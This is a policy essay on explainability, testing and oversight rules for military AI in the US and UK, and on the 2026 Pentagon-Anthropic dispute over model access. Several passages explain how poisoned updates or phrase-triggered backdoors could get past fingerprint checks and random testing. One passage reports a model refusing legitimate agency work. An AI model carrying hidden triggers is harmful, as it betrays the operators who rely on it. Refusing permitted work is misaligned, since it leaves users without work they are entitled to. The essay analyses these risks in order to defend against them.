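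The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that the resulting unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with two civilian agencies, and events at which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security weaknesses. The plan does not make the use of a model depend on the success of this work, so a commander may already deploy the kind of system that it describes as poorly understood.

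### The assessment law of December 2025

In the annual defence policy act (NDAA) for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop one standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, requirements to document how developers built a model, and time periods for validating it. A team under the chief digital and AI officer has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework. The Pentagon must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

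A system counts as major only if it affects an important information system, has at least 500 users in the department each year, and supports military operations or other departmental work. A target recommendation program used by 300 analysts would therefore be exempt from mandatory assessment, however many people it selected for attack, while a personnel program with 600 users could be subject to it. The number of users is a poor guide to the harm a targeting program can do, though it predicts reasonably well how widely an error in office software will spread.

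The documentation requirement could be useful for the systems it covers. If the Lavender sources are right about the training data, records of that data would have shown that the examples of militants included civil defence workers, but not how strongly the model relied on what those workers had in common. Section 1533 does not mention explanations or access to internals, but the team is free to add elements to the framework, so it could require a search for backdoors in a model's weights.

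The same act addresses tampering more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1512 requires a security policy that covers poisoned training data and unauthorised access, among other threats. Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using AI from certain companies and countries, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver. A ban by origin is much easier to enforce than an inspection requirement, and it makes some sense while backdoor detectors are unreliable on unfamiliar models. But it does not protect against an American model that a contractor has fine-tuned on poisoned data.

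For intelligence agencies, section 6603 calls for testing standards that evaluate transparency along with eight other qualities, such as performance, safety and fairness. Transparency is hard to test unless the standards specify who a model should be transparent to. An agency could give a model a high score for good documentation even if nobody can trace how it produced a particular output.

### The memorandum of June 2026 and the missing directive

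On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a new policy on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It requires them to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The same paragraph restricts what suppliers may do to a system in service, an issue in the dispute over commercial models. The memorandum does not use the words "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent". Its definitions are close to the argument that armies need predictability more than explanation.

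| Term | Meaning in the memorandum | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | A record of trials under those conditions |
| Robustness | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones | Trials with new places, sensors and enemy tactics |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Behaviour before and after training, perhaps with tests of internals |
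| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes, and correct it | Logs, alarms and a working way to stop it |

Steerability is the term most relevant to interpretability, because it refers to internal behaviour. But people can steer a model without being able to interpret it. The model that Marks and colleagues trained was steerable in this sense, but outsiders could not see the objective they had given it. To rule out such cases, an agency would have to test for undisclosed objectives as well as intended ones.

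Controllability has a similar gap. Monitoring outcomes works much better for missile defence than for choosing individuals to attack. An operator working through a list of suspected militants may be able to switch the software off at any moment but see no reason to, because the mistakes do not appear on the screen.

The White House ordered standardized methods for testing and verification within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The agencies were to submit these methods to two senior officials for review before any publication. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, an AI test range and new research on its four properties. That research could benefit interpretability, since a model's internal behaviour is easier to shape if somebody can read it. The memorandum does not make this connection, although the Action Plan had named interpretability as a priority a year earlier.

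NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes. The framework that accompanied the older memorandum required agencies to assess risks and to test and monitor uses it called high-impact. The new memorandum ordered a replacement policy, including reporting requirements, within 90 days. Whether protections have weakened therefore depends on documents that were still pending in June. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* offers a favourable reading, in which the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements.

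The memorandum gave the Pentagon the same 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. Outsiders cannot tell whether a new version will keep the passage on explainable technologies. The memorandum would allow the Pentagon to keep or drop it, because the update must be consistent with the memorandum's four properties, and none of them depends on an explanation.

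A revision may also exist that has not been made public. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how American forces select targets. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and the newest public version dates from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

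A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would manage the risks of rewriting the directive quickly. Gallego was particularly concerned about any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. He was right to focus on testing, because the American rules require so little explanation that testing has to provide most of the evidence that a system is safe to use. If testing were shortened, there would be little other evidence to make up for the loss.

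MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, a new Pentagon instruction has required teams that write software with AI to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. They must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. This works because a second engineer can read ordinary code, but the Pentagon has no equivalent way to review the weights of a targeting model.

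### Proposals for the 2027 defence act

In summer 2026 members of Congress tried to put parts of this policy into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 defence act, which includes a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the text as largely supportive of the Pentagon's use of such weapons. The draft would make the existing senior review a legal requirement and create a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Systems would also have to allow human supervision and intervention, and keep records of target selection data and logic.

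For a system with written rules, a record of the "logic" can name the rule that led to a selection. A neural model has no such rule to record. A contractor could instead save the model's version, the exact input, the score and the threshold. For a language model that chooses its words partly at random, the contractor would also need to save its settings. An investigator could then run the case again and get the same result, so the record would be a good one, but it would not explain the result. For example, an investigator could rerun the toy vehicle network and see it give a moving vehicle with a hot engine a score of zero every time without learning why.

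A contractor might offer a saliency map or a written justification as the record of logic. Either could misrepresent the model's computation, so the law or its regulations would have to include a method for checking it. Otherwise, contractors could meet the requirement with text that looks like reasoning but is unreliable for investigators.

Even the plainest reading would produce the kind of log that could settle much of the dispute about Lavender. A log of 37,000 records, at ten kilobytes each, would take up 370 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Drone video would need far more space, but storage is not a serious argument against recording how a program selected people.

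The Senate text relies on the Pentagon's director of operational testing to establish that systems work against an enemy who adapts. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut this office's funding by two-thirds. Opaque systems need more trials than interpretable ones, so the cut would reduce the office's capacity while its workload grew.

The House version is shorter. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but leaves the details to the department. Officials can change a directive faster than Congress can change a law, which is useful because AI develops quickly, but it also means a later secretary can remove a safeguard just as fast. The House passed its version of the whole act by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

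### What Gillibrand's bill would require

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, had introduced a much more detailed bill, S. 4656, on 2 June. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), creates a category of high-consequence applications that includes target recommendation for lethal operations. This category would clearly cover a program like Lavender, without the argument that Article 36 reviews still face about whether software is a weapon. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each application in writing before operational use.

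The approving official would first have to ensure that the Pentagon had completed realistic tests and a legal review, documented known failures, and created logs that support later investigation. The bill would also require that people who rely on the outputs have access to the information they need to understand the basis of significant outputs, "to the extent technically feasible".

That qualification is the most important part of the sentence. If a target score adds up a few points for known facts, it is feasible to show the user every point. For an image classifier, a developer can supply a heatmap, although it may mislead. For a language model that compares two long plans, no current tool can give a complete and faithful account, so the user might be entitled to almost nothing. The requirement is therefore weakest for the most opaque models. It could even give contractors a reason to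 choose one, since they would have to tell users more about a readable model.

Without the qualification, the bill would effectively ban most large neural models from high-consequence work, including missile defence, where the case for using them is strongest. A better compromise might specify what must happen when an explanation is missing. For example, if the basis of a targeting recommendation is not available, the law could require analysts to confirm the target from separate evidence. This rule would match the existing duty to verify targets and would not depend on progress in interpretability.

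Gillibrand's bill requires the technologies and data sources in the autonomous weapons it permits to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable to relevant personnel". This closely follows Directive 3000.09, except that the directive says "explainable by". Under the directive's wording, it may be enough that an engineer can explain the system, while the bill's wording suggests that somebody has to explain it to the people who use it. The bill limits the duty to what is practicable and consistent with military necessity. At least 30 days before fielding each system, the defence secretary would have to certify to Congress that it meets the conditions. The certificate must summarise the legal review and the tests, but the bill does not require any evidence that the system is explainable.

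The bill would also require developers of the most advanced models to report stolen weights or poisoned training data within 72 hours of discovery, and previously undisclosed backdoors or deceptive behaviour within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress, so the armed services committees should learn of a serious backdoor within two weeks of its discovery. But the deadlines apply only once somebody finds a problem, and the bill does not oblige companies to search their models' weights, so those that search hardest would have the most to report.

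The Senate committee's text would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Gillibrand's bill would also ban it from selecting nuclear targets. These bans require no explanation, record or test, because AI would not be allowed to do the tasks.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text of the defence act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The main disagreements concern total spending and military action against Iran. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that work on the joint text is under way, and in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, a senior member of the Senate committee expects the act and defence spending to be settled together. Gillibrand's bill will have to be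 reintroduced if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Similar proposals are likely to return, because Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised closer oversight of the Pentagon.

### Britain's JSP 936

British policy starts from the needs of decision-makers. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy, lists understanding as one of five principles. Relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers must include the means for this from the start. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turned the policy into instructions in November 2024. This joint service publication binds the ministry's staff, who can apply its requirements to suppliers through contracts.

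Under the policy, the required understanding differs by role. Some people need only a general idea of what AI does well and badly, while others must know a system's purpose, when not to use it, and how it fails. The policy also states that some machine learning systems are difficult to explain fully. For those systems, the ministry must be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs" well enough to satisfy the people who are formally accountable.

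Because of the word "either," a project can satisfy this sentence by auditing outputs through query-only tests, without anyone examining the weights. The accountable person must judge whether that is enough. An official who understands the limits of such tests may ask for more, but others may accept a high average score.

JSP 936 covers a system's whole life, from planning to disposal. The table illustrates how its general approach applies to the tank classifier. The entries are not quoted from the publication.

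| Stage | Who needs to understand | What they need to know | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The officer who requests the system | Which decision it will support, and where nobody should use it | A written purpose and a first assessment of ethical risk |
| Development | Engineers and suppliers | What the photographs contain and what the model relies on | Data records, and tests with tanks on tarmac |
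| Acceptance | Safety assessors and the approving official | How often it fails, and in which conditions | Test results broken down by ground, weather and sensor |
| Use | Operators and their commander | When to distrust an output | Training, written limits and reports of errors |
| Update | Engineers and the approving official | What has changed since the last approval | Version records and repeated tests |

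In British practice, much of this evidence normally goes into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Gaps in the evidence are easier to see in a safety case than in a pile of test reports. The classifier's safety case might include the claim that the model recognises tanks in towns, and an assessor could ask which results support it. If 95 per cent of the test pictures showed vehicles on their usual ground, very few results would support that claim.

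The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and read it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The contractor had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open, and the ministry accepted the work anyway. Engineers understood in principle how the Nimrod's fuel pipes and hot air ducts worked. Assessors know less about how a neural model works, so they could overlook missing work even more easily.

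The more serious the remaining risk, the more senior the person responsible for it. JSP 936 requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how they apply the principles. Projects with greater ethical risks need approval at a higher level. Risk to life also falls under the older system of *duty holders*, named people in the chain of command who answer for dangerous activities. A duty holder may accept a risk only if it is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing it further would take grossly disproportionate effort.

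This standard can be demanding for an opaque model, even though it does not require an explanation. If a recogniser has passed only 30 trials in smoke, another 270 without a failure would reduce the upper bound on its failure rate there from about 9.5 to 1 per cent. If the extra trials would take a week of work, a duty holder could hardly claim without them that the risk was as low as practicable. The same reasoning could support scanning the weights for backdoors, once such scans are cheap and reliable enough.

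Duty holding mainly protects service personnel and the public from accidents. In war, civilians near a target depend much more on the law of targeting and on a commander's judgement. A system could therefore have strong evidence that it is safe for its operators but poor evidence that it can recognise civilians, unless the approving officials ask about both.

### The requirements compared

"Outside check" in the table means a role that the rule, or a law directly linked to it, creates for someone outside the defence ministry. Courts, auditors and legislatures also have other powers.

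| Rule | Explanation | Records | Testing | Inspection of internals | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Traceable" principle, 2020 | "Appropriate understanding" | Yes | Not in this principle | No | None |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Yes, without a standard | Yes | Yes | No | Congress, through reports and notice of waivers |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Research only | No | Recommended | Research only | Academics could take part in tests |
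| Section 1533, 2025 | No | Yes, on development | Yes | Not mentioned | Briefings to Congress |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | No | Not specifically | Yes | Not mentioned | Other parts of the executive |
| Senate committee text, proposed | Only if "logic" means reasons | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not clear |
| House text, proposed | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Not mentioned | Not clear |
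| S. 4656, proposed | Where technically feasible | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Notices and certificates to Congress |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Understanding suited to the role | Yes | Yes | Possible, as one form of audit | None of its own |

Officials could interpret several of these rules, such as the requirement that a system be "auditable", as allowing an inspector to read its weights. But the rules do not mention weights, and a supplier could refuse on that basis. A government that wants internal access will therefore have to write it into the contract and name the people who may use it.

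### Secrecy as a second layer of opacity

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, the American law professor Ashley Deeks sets out her idea of a "double black box", an opaque model behind military secrecy. Deeks has worked as a national security lawyer in the White House.

Her argument depends on how democracies usually deal with opaque software. If a city uses an unexplained score to investigate welfare fraud, the people it accuses can go to court, journalists can request documents, and researchers can look for bias in the results. None of them has to understand the model's weights to discover that it treats people unfairly. Secrecy removes most of these checks from military systems. The remaining overseers, such as congressional committees and inspectors general, can see classified material but often lack the time and technical staff to assess a model. They also struggle to find out about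 programmes nobody has told them about.

Deeks therefore expects that better technology will not be enough to inform the public. Even if researchers could read every feature in a targeting model, the public would still not know which features it used. Publishing rules such as JSP 936 and section 1533 has similarly limited value, because only people with access to the test results can tell whether a project has met them.

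Gillibrand's bill requires a summary of testing but does not say how detailed it must be. Congress could receive a truthful one-page summary that reports 3,000 trials without a failure but omits how few of them took place in smoke.

The risk that an enemy will exploit inspection results is a good reason to limit who sees them, but it does not justify withholding them from inspectors with security clearance. An enemy who learns a system's threshold, or the pattern of netting that defeats it, can use that knowledge to escape or to kill. Defenders of secrecy also note that Congress has overseen stealth aircraft and submarines without telling the public how they work. That precedent applies less well to neural models, because a committee could ask an aircraft's engineers why it crashed and usually expect an answer, while a neural model's developers may not know why it failed.

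Deeks models oversight on covert action law, which requires the president to approve a covert operation and inform selected members of Congress. Similar rules for high-risk AI would require a named official to approve each use and give a few outsiders the right to ask questions. Gillibrand's system of written approvals and notices is partly similar. Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice before the first operational use of a category of application, but in extraordinary circumstances the secretary could delay notice until 48 hours afterwards. Deeks also sees a role for allies and technology companies, which sometimes know about secret systems and can refuse to cooperate. Their interests differ from the public's, so they may not be a reliable replacement for courts.

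### Positions in international talks

When states discuss military AI with one another, they mostly use "transparent" to mean transparent to their own staff. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says states should develop military AI with methods, data and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Britain and more than 50 other states have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding and gives no state the right to examine another's models.

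In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This wording concerns a weapon's effects, so a well-tested opaque system might be allowed if its users could explain what it would do. But a state that could not explain its system's behaviour at all would have to give it up, which neither the United States nor the United Kingdom requires.

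China's 2022 proposal would prohibit a narrow class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Among other characteristics, these weapons cannot be stopped once they start, and they learn to act in ways that exceed human expectations. A model that is stable but unexplained does not necessarily have either characteristic. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The four approaches differ on what to prohibit, but none provides for foreign inspectors, so each state would judge whether its own systems comply.

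## Access to commercial models on classified networks

No US rule expressly gives inspectors the right to read a model's weights, so access to a commercial model depends on what the buyer and supplier agree to. A 2026 legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic revealed in unusual detail what each side can see, change and test once a language model runs on a military network.

### How the dispute arose

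American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

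On 27 February 2026 the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He issued two designations in early March, each under a different law, and Anthropic challenged both. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors but objected to the use of a law meant to stop sabotage. A federal court in California overturned one designation on 27 August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic on 13 October asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

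### What Anthropic could see and change

The Pentagon's risk assessment was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a much more limited role for the supplier. After delivering the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy. The weights stay fixed, so the model does not change on its own. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the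 monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and might not notice if somebody broke it.

Most of this account comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, who has an interest in the outcome. But the government offered no evidence against it and changed its own argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers feared that Anthropic might deliver an update it had secretly poisoned, and they wrote that real-time access to the deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

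Anthropic's lack of access also hurts safety. In negotiations, its chief executive said that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic cannot see prompts or risk scores, so it will not learn how the model fails on classified work unless the Pentagon tells it. The Pentagon sees those failures but knows much less than Anthropic about the training that may have caused them.

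### What the Pentagon could test

Before a new Claude model goes into service, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its responses with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's record contained no explanation of why such tests would fail to reveal hidden biases or drift, a gradual worsening of the model's behaviour.

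A technical answer, absent from the Pentagon's record, is that tests with ordinary prompts can easily miss a planted behaviour that almost never appears. Suppose a poisoned update makes a model refuse one type of request, which accounts for one in 10,000 of the Pentagon's prompts. If testers draw 5,000 prompts at random from past work, there is a 61 per cent chance that none is of this type. Testers can add more prompts about critical operations, but they would still miss a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary phrase.

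Access to the weights would help less than one might expect. TrojAI's teams could subtract a public model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy. According to Anthropic's declaration, a Claude model can't be patched like ordinary software and has to be completely replaced by a newly trained one. If the new model were trained from scratch, nearly all its weights would differ from the old model's even without tampering, so subtracting them would reveal little.

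The Pentagon can protect itself more simply by keeping the old model until it is satisfied with the new one. It could also run both models on the same prompts for several weeks and have people examine the cases where the outputs disagree. This would not rule out a backdoor, but it would limit the damage from a bad update without requiring access to the models' internals.

### Two courts on the same model

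Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and Lin observed that many suppliers of defence software could hide an unwanted function in an update.

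She found no reason to suspect Anthropic in particular of planning sabotage. She did not have to decide whether Claude Gov is free of backdoors, so her ruling does not establish that it is.

The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They formed the majority when the appeals court ruled two to one for the government. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they concluded the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access after delivery. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could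 manipulate the deployed model, but the court also relied on the possibility of future updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court required only a reasonable concern, not proof of bad intent. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Judge Lin had discussed what appears to be the same episode. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The episode shows that training can stop a model from doing legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, a different version. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought this law also required malicious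 intent.

Both courts accepted that a supplier influences a model mainly through training. The majority's reasoning is strongest where the buyer cannot tell whether a model has been poisoned and so has to decide whether to trust the supplier, but it applies to every supplier of an opaque model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael's estimate that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models by September. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one and lets the Pentagon compare their models' answers, but it does not make any of the models easier to inspect.

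### NSPM-11's clause on supplier control

The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, is meant to settle who controls AI systems from all suppliers. According to Crowell & Moring, contracts must ensure that neither suppliers nor adversaries can prevent an AI system's use, impair it or substantially change it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds the words "without prior approval", so suppliers can still deliver updates that the government has approved. The memorandum also directs the defence secretary and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

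It gives the government no express right to inspect weights, although an agency could hardly be sure that a supplier had complied without inspecting something. The agency can make two checks without understanding the model. It can check for a remote off switch by examining the network and confirming that the model runs without a connection to the supplier. It can also check that nobody has changed the model by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short number that would almost certainly be different if a single weight had changed.

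A backdoor in the weights is much harder to exclude. Suppose a supplier trained a model to give useless answers whenever a certain phrase appeared. The supplier could later publish the phrase in a news article that an intelligence analyst feeds into the model. This would degrade the system even though the network had no outside connection and the fingerprint matched. There is no evidence that any supplier has done this. A contract can forbid backdoors and set penalties, but only a search of the model could reveal one before it is triggered, and existing detectors are unreliable on large language models.

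It is also unclear whether a model's ordinary refusals count as preventing use. If they do, the clause limits how suppliers may train models for the government as well as what they do after delivery. The appeals court's reasoning about the supply-chain law gives some support to this broader reading. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use that law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

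### What the released contracts reveal

In September 2026, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon had sought a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The request appeared in a heavily redacted contract update, labelled P00003, which was among the documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The update expanded a 2025 agreement for prototypes worth up to $200 million over two years. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models.

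The status of P00003 is disputed. OpenAI says it is an early draft, that the company rejected its wording and that the final contract does not contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. A separate paper signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard that answer while the Pentagon investigated. The document is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but not that OpenAI accepted it.

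A refusal rate is easy to measure with queries, but the result depends on the prompts. Suppose testers send 900 routine requests and 100 about targeting, and the model refuses one of the routine requests and 20 of the others. The overall rate is 2.1 per cent, but the rate for targeting is 20 per cent. A contract that sets a limit on refusals would have to specify the prompts. It would also need a separate measure of quality, because a model that has learned not to refuse may instead give a poor answer, which is much harder for a user to spot than a refusal.

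Special versions also complicate inspection, because most outside evaluators test the versions that companies sell to the public. If a supplier changes a model's training to reduce refusals, their results may not apply to the military version, and the Pentagon would have to repeat the evaluations or obtain the supplier's own. Claude Gov already has different safeguards from the commercial Claude, and the CDC's experience shows how much the choice of version can matter to a user.

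### Ways to give a government deeper access

A government that wants to inspect a supplier's model more closely could send inspectors to the company, extend its tests in classified facilities, or hold a copy of the weights. The Federation of American Scientists recommends two less direct methods: research agreements and a preference for interpretable systems in procurement.

| Arrangement | What the inspector sees | What the supplier risks | What stays hidden |
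|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared evaluators at the developer's premises | Weights, activations, training data and staff, if the contract allows | Leaks of trade secrets | How the armed forces use and adapt the model |
| Government tests in a classified facility | Outputs on real military tasks | Little, if testers only send prompts | Training, internals and rare triggers |
| Government custody of weights | The weights, and activations on classified inputs | Theft, or changes it did not approve | Training data and the reasons for design choices |
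| Research agreements | Whatever the partners choose to study | Publicity for weaknesses | Everything outside the agreement |
| Preference in procurement | Evidence that bidders submit | Loss of contracts to more readable systems | Anything bidders leave out |

**Cleared evaluators on site** could learn the most about how a supplier made its model. They could search the training data for poisoned examples, ask engineers why a behaviour appeared and test the model's internals while the weights stayed on the company's computers. Anthropic's agreement with the evaluator METR is a civilian precedent. They could also know which military tasks matter, though they could not take classified prompts into an ordinary office. Some companies could provide a suitable site. Anthropic, for example, received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which suggests a new supplier might wait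 about as long.

The supplier would worry most that inspectors work for a customer that also buys from its rivals. A contract could temporarily ban inspectors from joining a competitor and restrict what they write down, but they would still remember any training methods they learned about. The government would worry that the company might show its evaluators one model and deliver another. Evaluators could check this by comparing a fingerprint of the file they examined with one of the file on the classified network, as long as nobody fine-tuned the model in between.

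Models are already tested in classified facilities, and officials could learn much more from these tests without access to the weights. They could ask for next-token probabilities, permission to write the start of the model's answer and a way to turn off the chat format. Access of this kind helped automated auditors find hidden behaviours more than most tools that examine a model's internals did. The supplier would risk little, because the tests would run on a network it cannot see. But testers who find a strange behaviour may be unable to explain it without the training data, and secrecy may prevent them from showing the supplier the prompt that caused it.

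*Custody of weights* would give the government the most independence. It requires more than a copy of the model on a government network, because the contract may forbid officials from opening the file, or a cloud provider may hold the encryption keys. With full custody, inspectors could search for backdoors, train probes on classified messages, and remove information from the activations to see whether the outputs change. They could repeat these tests after a dispute with the supplier, and the supplier could not withdraw the model.

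Giving officials a copy of the weights is the most dangerous arrangement for the supplier. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied it would have the product of an extremely expensive training run, and the company could not take it back. Officials could also fine-tune their copy for uses the supplier had refused to support. A compromise would be to keep the weights encrypted on a secure machine that runs approved tests and releases only the results. This would reduce the risk of theft but make it harder to follow up an unexpected finding with a test that nobody had approved.

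The Federation of American Scientists proposes research agreements under which AI companies and interpretability organisations would work with agencies such as DARPA, whose experts would attack systems intended for high-stakes uses. Researchers would then study the models' internals to find out why an attack worked and how to prevent it. Starting from a known weakness suits current interpretability tools, which work better when researchers already know what they are looking for. These agreements cannot replace inspection, however, because companies can decline to take part and can help decide which problems to study.

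The procurement proposal would give suppliers a financial reason to build systems that people can understand, because agencies would count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one with the same performance costs $11 million. If the agency adds 20 per cent to the opaque bid to reflect the risk, that bid becomes $12 million and loses. The percentage would be difficult to set. The Federation of American Scientists admits that the preference requires a way to rank systems by interpretability, which is hard to define at present. Until such a ranking exists, a supplier could win the preference with attractive explanations that do not match the model's computation.

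A buyer with limited bargaining power should probably ask first for records of the training data and better query tools, because these expose the supplier to less risk than custody and would still let the buyer answer many practical questions. Custody is easier to justify for a model that the armed forces could not quickly replace.

### Open-weight models

An agency does not have to negotiate for internal access to an *open-weight model*, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Once the agency installs the model on a classified network, the developer cannot switch it off or change it remotely, which NSPM-11 forbids. The memorandum encourages agencies to adapt both open-source and commercial models. If a contractor fine-tunes an open-weight model for military use, inspectors can download the original and compare the two sets of weights.

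Publishing a model's weights does not make it interpretable, and the training data is often withheld, which leaves an inspector unable to list its contents. Anyone can search published weights for a particular backdoor, but an inspector cannot assume that many people have. An agency that relies on such a model may also have no one obliged to repair it.

An enemy can download the same model file and test millions of inputs against it without the armed forces noticing. Attackers can also use the software that inspectors use to reconstruct triggers, searching for small changes to an image or document that force a chosen output. If the military then fine-tunes its copy in secret, some of these attacks may stop working. RAND's finding that attacks are specific to each model is somewhat reassuring, but an enemy who has the original still has a large advantage over one who doesn't.

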